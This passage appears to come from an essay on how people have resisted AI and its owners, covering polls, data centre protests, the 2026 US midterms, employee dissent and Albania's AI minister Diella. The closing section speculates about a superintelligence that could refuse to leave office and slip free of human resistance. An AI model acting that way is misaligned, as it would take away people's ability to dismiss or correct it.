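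The Heartland question was weak in a different way because its phrase "If AI continues to improve" led people to imagine a system that works well, without specifying who would own it, what it would aim for or whether anyone could switch it off. A respondent who pictured a neutral expert and one who pictured a technology company's product were answering different questions. Pollsters cannot fix this by describing a superintelligence in more detail, because nobody knows what one would be like.

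Surveys are more reliable for comparing support across tasks than for predicting overall support. In Germany, the UK and Japan, respondents preferred AI that assists people to AI that replaces them, and preferred using AI for routine work to using it for major decisions. Because the same order appears in different countries and with different questions, it probably reflects what people think. These preferences are also a reason to doubt that a public would vote today to hand its government to an AI.

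Opinion polling is much weaker evidence about what people would do under an AI ruler than about their current opinions. People might get used to AI rule, come to depend on it or find it worse than they had imagined. Polls also rarely measure what people would risk for their opinions, so they provide little evidence about people's thresholds for joining a protest.

Survey questions about a single handover of power can also fail to measure support for smaller steps towards one. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 30.6% of participants were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 26.6% with it representing those arguments, and 9.5% with it attending a meeting in their place. The organisers suspect that these attitudes will change over time, and warn that letting AI decide could become the default. People who would vote against an AI government might still end up with something close to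 one by accepting a little more help from AI each year.

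## How people have acted toward AI and its owners so far

People can answer a poll without giving anything up, so their actions are a useful check on what they say. Their actions toward AI have been mixed. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from about 900 million in February. In the same year, campaigners across the United States stopped or delayed dozens of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that chatbots run on.

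### Using AI and accepting its makers

If OpenAI's figure is right, about one person in seven uses ChatGPT every week. The figure includes both people who ask one question and people who work with the chatbot all day. It is good evidence that people find the product useful, but much weaker evidence that they accept the company's power. A student may use ChatGPT because classmates do, and an office worker because an employer requires it. Weekly use also doesn't show whether people would accept being ruled by the company, because a company that only answers questions does not yet rule them.

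Many customers who objected to OpenAI's work with the US military apparently switched to another chatbot rather than giving up AI. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department use its systems for classified work, and critics feared that this would allow mass surveillance. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Within days, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans to the agreement, but Claude, a rival chatbot from Anthropic, went to the top of Apple's US download chart.

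Customers have also protested to keep an AI model. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, people attached to one of them, GPT-4o, complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when, by its own account, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

In both cases customers had leverage because OpenAI wanted their money and they could switch to another company's system. If one company owned the only capable system, leaving would hurt its customers more and the company less. The residents of the town with automated waterworks could not delete the control system.

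### Opposition to data centres

A data centre affects its neighbours whether or not they use AI. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 across 49 states three months later, and these groups collected more than 235,000 signatures. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first.

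The rise then slowed. Between April and June, opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, and the number of opposition groups reached only 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). But some local governments had begun to impose moratoriums before any developer applied, which may have left fewer projects to block.

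These totals need some care because Data Center Watch belongs to a security consultancy that sells research on the political risks of such projects, and so gains when the risks look large. The category "blocked or delayed" also combines projects that nobody will build with projects that will open a few months late. And opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could be late, and listed shortages of power and grid equipment alongside community opposition.

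Individual cases show the effect of local pressure more clearly. In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, developers proposed a project that would have funded half the city's budget. Mayor John Higdon told Fortune (2026) that the messages he received were "999 to one against". He warned the developers that the council would reject the project unanimously, and they withdrew it. Higdon was sure that any member who voted for it would have lost office. Although residents had no ownership or control of the company, they could threaten the few officials whose permission it needed.

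Developers have other ways to get permission. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year ban on data centres in its rural areas but rescinded it after a developer sued (TechRadar, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, 2026). A company can also build in the next county or state, and then the first town's refusal does it little harm.

#### What the opponents oppose

Few opponents of data centres seem to be thinking about rule by machines. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and let opponents give their reasons in their own words. Among respondents, 28% mentioned the environment (often water), 15% their quality of life (including noise), and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad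 distrust of AI or its industry.

The opposition also includes people who otherwise agree on little. Humans First is a conservative group, and a Republican co-founded the protest group in Lubbock, Texas. Ranchers worried about wells can march with people who fear for their jobs or distrust the companies.

Such an alliance may be easy to split. A company can satisfy people who object to higher bills by paying for the power lines itself, as several now offer to do, but that does not address objections to surveillance or to a few firms controlling a technology that everyone will need.

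European campaigners put more weight on those wider fears. On 6 and 7 November 2026, a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres protested in about 15 countries to demand a moratorium on large data centres. Its published grievances include energy bills, housing, jobs, water, surveillance, militarisation and the threat that large technology companies pose to democracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). The coalition says it does not oppose progress or want to close existing data centres.

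In Amsterdam, more than 100 activists occupied the site of a Microsoft data centre that will cost over $1 billion, and some climbed a crane. Police reportedly detained between 150 and 200 people, according to Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests*. About 100 people gathered outside Poland's parliament and only a dozen outside a data centre near Berlin, Mediafax's *Revoltă împotriva inteligenței artificiale se extinde Europa* reports. In October, more than 1,000 people had come to Milan for what the organisers called Italy's first national demonstration against data centres, according to CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*. Judging by these turnouts, the protesters are a network of committed people rather than a mass movement.

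### The American elections of November 2026

Voting takes less commitment than occupying a building site, and far more people do it. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress and took at least five governorships from the Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. Those five states hold 37% of planned American data centre capacity, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio had promised some kind of pause on building data centres.

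The clearest evidence comes from local referendums, because voters in them were deciding only about data centres. The research firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 of these votes in 12 states. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where officials had finished counting. The measures ranged from permanent bans to advisory votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Places that hold such votes probably have organised opponents already, so the results may overstate support for restrictions in a typical town. Few people took part in the referendums. The campaigning outlet More Perfect Union counted about 266,000 votes on local moratoriums, with 77%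 in favour.

Data centres probably did not decide the national result. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress, far fewer than named corruption or the cost of living. Petrol cost more than on any previous election day. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% called data centres crucial and another 33% called them a major factor. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won by 57% to 41% (Scripps News, *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, 2026), a margin probably too wide to attribute to one issue that most voters ranked below others.

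The issues are also hard to separate, because many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. But some of them may have taken that view from candidates they already liked. In The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026), an investment strategist at Amundi called the elections a "referendum on AI", a claim that goes well beyond this evidence.

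The candidates still acted as though the issue mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. In the summer he suspended new grid connections for data centres, and in September he told regulators to stop issuing permits until the state had audited its grid. Regulators still issued some permits, and he lost the election anyway. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley backed a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent, who took a harder line. Voters can change policy this way even when another issue decides the race.

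#### The owners' money

People who own or fund AI companies spent heavily on the same elections. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns.

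The money worked better when the public was less aware of it. Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen helped finance, spent against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favoured regulation, and he lost a primary for Congress in the spring. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI funds put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. The people running the funds had apparently noticed that their support could hurt a candidate.

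The second of those funds, Public First, supports stricter rules for AI and received at least $20 million from Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026). Rival parts of the AI industry were therefore competing for votes, much as factions of Greek oligarchs competed for commoners' support. They needed votes because AI companies cannot yet get their way without elected legislators.

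#### What followed

The first effects were a fall in data centre operators' shares and, two days after the vote, new commitments from OpenAI to the communities where it builds. OpenAI also plans to rename its data centres "AI compute campuses".

The new governors had not taken office by early November, so they had not yet acted on their promises. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the next governor of Georgia, said she would immediately order a pause, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. In Texas, Hinojosa would only have to keep Abbott's pause in place. Ohio's Amy Acton wants a moratorium that would still let companies build on old industrial land if they used union labour and covered all their utility costs. Donald Trump, who supports the industry, can veto any new limits Congress passes. Most analysts expected building to become slower and more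 expensive, but hardly any expected it to stop.

### Campaigns against AI itself

Some campaigners object to AI regardless of where companies build their data centres. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe. In February 2026 it marched through London with another group, Pull the Plug, past the British offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The organisers called the march the largest protest of its kind so far, and MIT Technology Review estimated the crowd at a couple of hundred.

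That is tiny compared with the majorities who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Olson's theory explains some of the gap, since everyone would benefit from a safer world whether or not they marched. A campaign against a data centre is easier to organise than one for a treaty to pause AI, because the harm is local, the neighbours know one another, and a council votes on a fixed date.

Small groups can use the influence of others. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter that PauseAI had organised, accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety testing for a model it had released months earlier.

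A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, one of two attacks there that month. Someone also shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in the fire-bombing or the shooting, and PauseAI condemned violence.

These attacks are very little evidence about the wider public, because any large country will have some people who act without waiting for anyone else (those with a threshold of zero, in Granovetter's terms). The attackers also gained no leverage, because a company can hire guards and its computers are somewhere else. The attacks may have made life harder for peaceful opponents, since private intelligence firms reportedly already sell dossiers on critics of data centres.

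### Dissent inside the companies

Employees have more leverage over AI companies than protesters do, because the companies cannot yet build AI without them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated. The threat was enough to overrule the board, and he was back within five days. Many employees also stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

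In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, which suggests that a concession may not last if it rests only on the company's word.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. The signatories have made their views known, but they are still doing the work. They would pose a real threat to their companies if enough of them refused to train a particular model or quit together. Each has reason to hesitate, because a company can easily replace one engineer and a rival may carry on regardless. They could also lose leverage as AI takes over more programming.

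### Machines in office

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government did not explain how people would supervise it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Some Albanians were sceptical at once, and one wrote on social media that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt.

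Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, argued for an AI minister, Diella, because Albania was "a country of cousins" and a machine had no friends and did not fear reprisals. The families of medieval Genoa hired a podestà, an outsider who governed the city, for the same reason. But the podestà depended on all the families for his pay, whereas Diella depended on the government and the agency that built it.

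Prosecutors soon put that agency's director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of links to a group that rigged bids for state contracts, and both lost their jobs, according to Mail.ru's *В Албании уволили создателей антикоррупционного ИИ-министра Диэллы*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on when Diella completed its first year. Even if a machine is immune to bribes, it depends on instructions and information from people who can be bribed.

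The actress Anila Bisha also sued over Diella, which uses her face and voice. She had agreed to appear as a virtual assistant on a government website, and says nobody asked her about a ministry. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella at once but let her case go ahead. Diella angered the opposition in parliament and drew a good deal of mockery, but there was no mass revolt. Albanians had little reason to rebel, because Rama was legally responsible for Diella's work and they could still vote him out.

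Voters elsewhere have been able to vote for candidates who promised to follow a chatbot. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would gather residents' views and tell him how to vote. He came last with 179 votes, while the winner had more than 28,000. A month later, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 votes in the primary, or about 3%.

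These results are weaker than one would expect from polls in which a quarter or more of people prefer AI to politicians. The comparison is a little unfair, since unknown candidates without a party usually do badly, whether a human or an AI would make their decisions. In both places, a human would also have held the seat, so voters had to trust him to follow the AI's decisions.

### How much the resistance has changed

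The table gives a judgement of how much public pressure contributed to some of the main changes.

| Change | Role of public pressure | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers withdrew the Matthews project | Decisive, by the mayor's account | None obvious |
| OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 | Decisive, but the model lasted only six months more | Fear of losing paying customers to rivals |
| New York paused permits for large data centres for a year | Strong, since the legislature had already passed a similar bill | Strain on the power grid |
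| Texas stopped issuing permits | Strong, since Abbott changed course during a campaign | Real doubts about the grid |
| OpenAI limited its military agreement | Probably strong, since the change came within days | Criticism from experts and employees |
| Denmark slowed new grid connections | Weak | Applications exceeded eight times the country's peak power use |
| Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in 2026 | Weak | The company's own worry about its hacking ability |

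New York's order was the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. King (2026) reports in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that it came a month after the legislature passed a bill. The order covers new sites that would use at least 50 megawatts, according to ECOS.

Public pressure has changed where AI companies build, and on what terms, much more than it has changed the AI they develop. It has stopped some construction projects and made companies pay more of the costs. There is little evidence that protesters have kept a powerful model off the market. When companies have restricted a model, they have usually cited its dangers.

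American data centre construction has also kept growing, with capacity under construction up 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to a property firm that The National cites. This does not prove that resistance failed, because many of those projects got their permits before the opposition grew, and the rise might have been larger without it. The effects of this year's bans will show in what companies start building in 2027 and 2028. Even then, if companies build less in a state such as Georgia, they may only have moved their projects to another state or country.

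### Acting against something far more capable

How people act toward AI today is good evidence of how publics respond to technologically advantaged elites. The owners of AI companies need land, electricity, permits, engineers and customers, and others have already withheld each of these with some success. The owners are also looking for ways around this resistance. Some companies now generate their own power, and after the Texas results Musk said data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing right now".

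A superintelligence would need most of the same things at first, so the methods of Matthews or Albany might delay its arrival. Those methods would be much less useful afterwards if it could find its own energy and repair its own machines. Its neighbours also might not object, since people have mostly resisted AI where it raised their bills or spoiled their view, and a very capable system could avoid doing either. Some users fought to keep GPT-4o, which suggests that some people would even defend such a system against anyone who tried to switch it off.

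No one has yet lived under a machine that could refuse to leave office. Diella serves under a prime minister, and ChatGPT's users can close the window. People may be relaxed about giving AI more to do because they have only met AI they can dismiss, so their current attitudes may be a poor guide to how they would feel once they could no longer dismiss it.

Opponents would also have trouble telling when to act, because residents can see a data centre being built but cannot see whether a company is training a far more capable system inside one that opened years ago.
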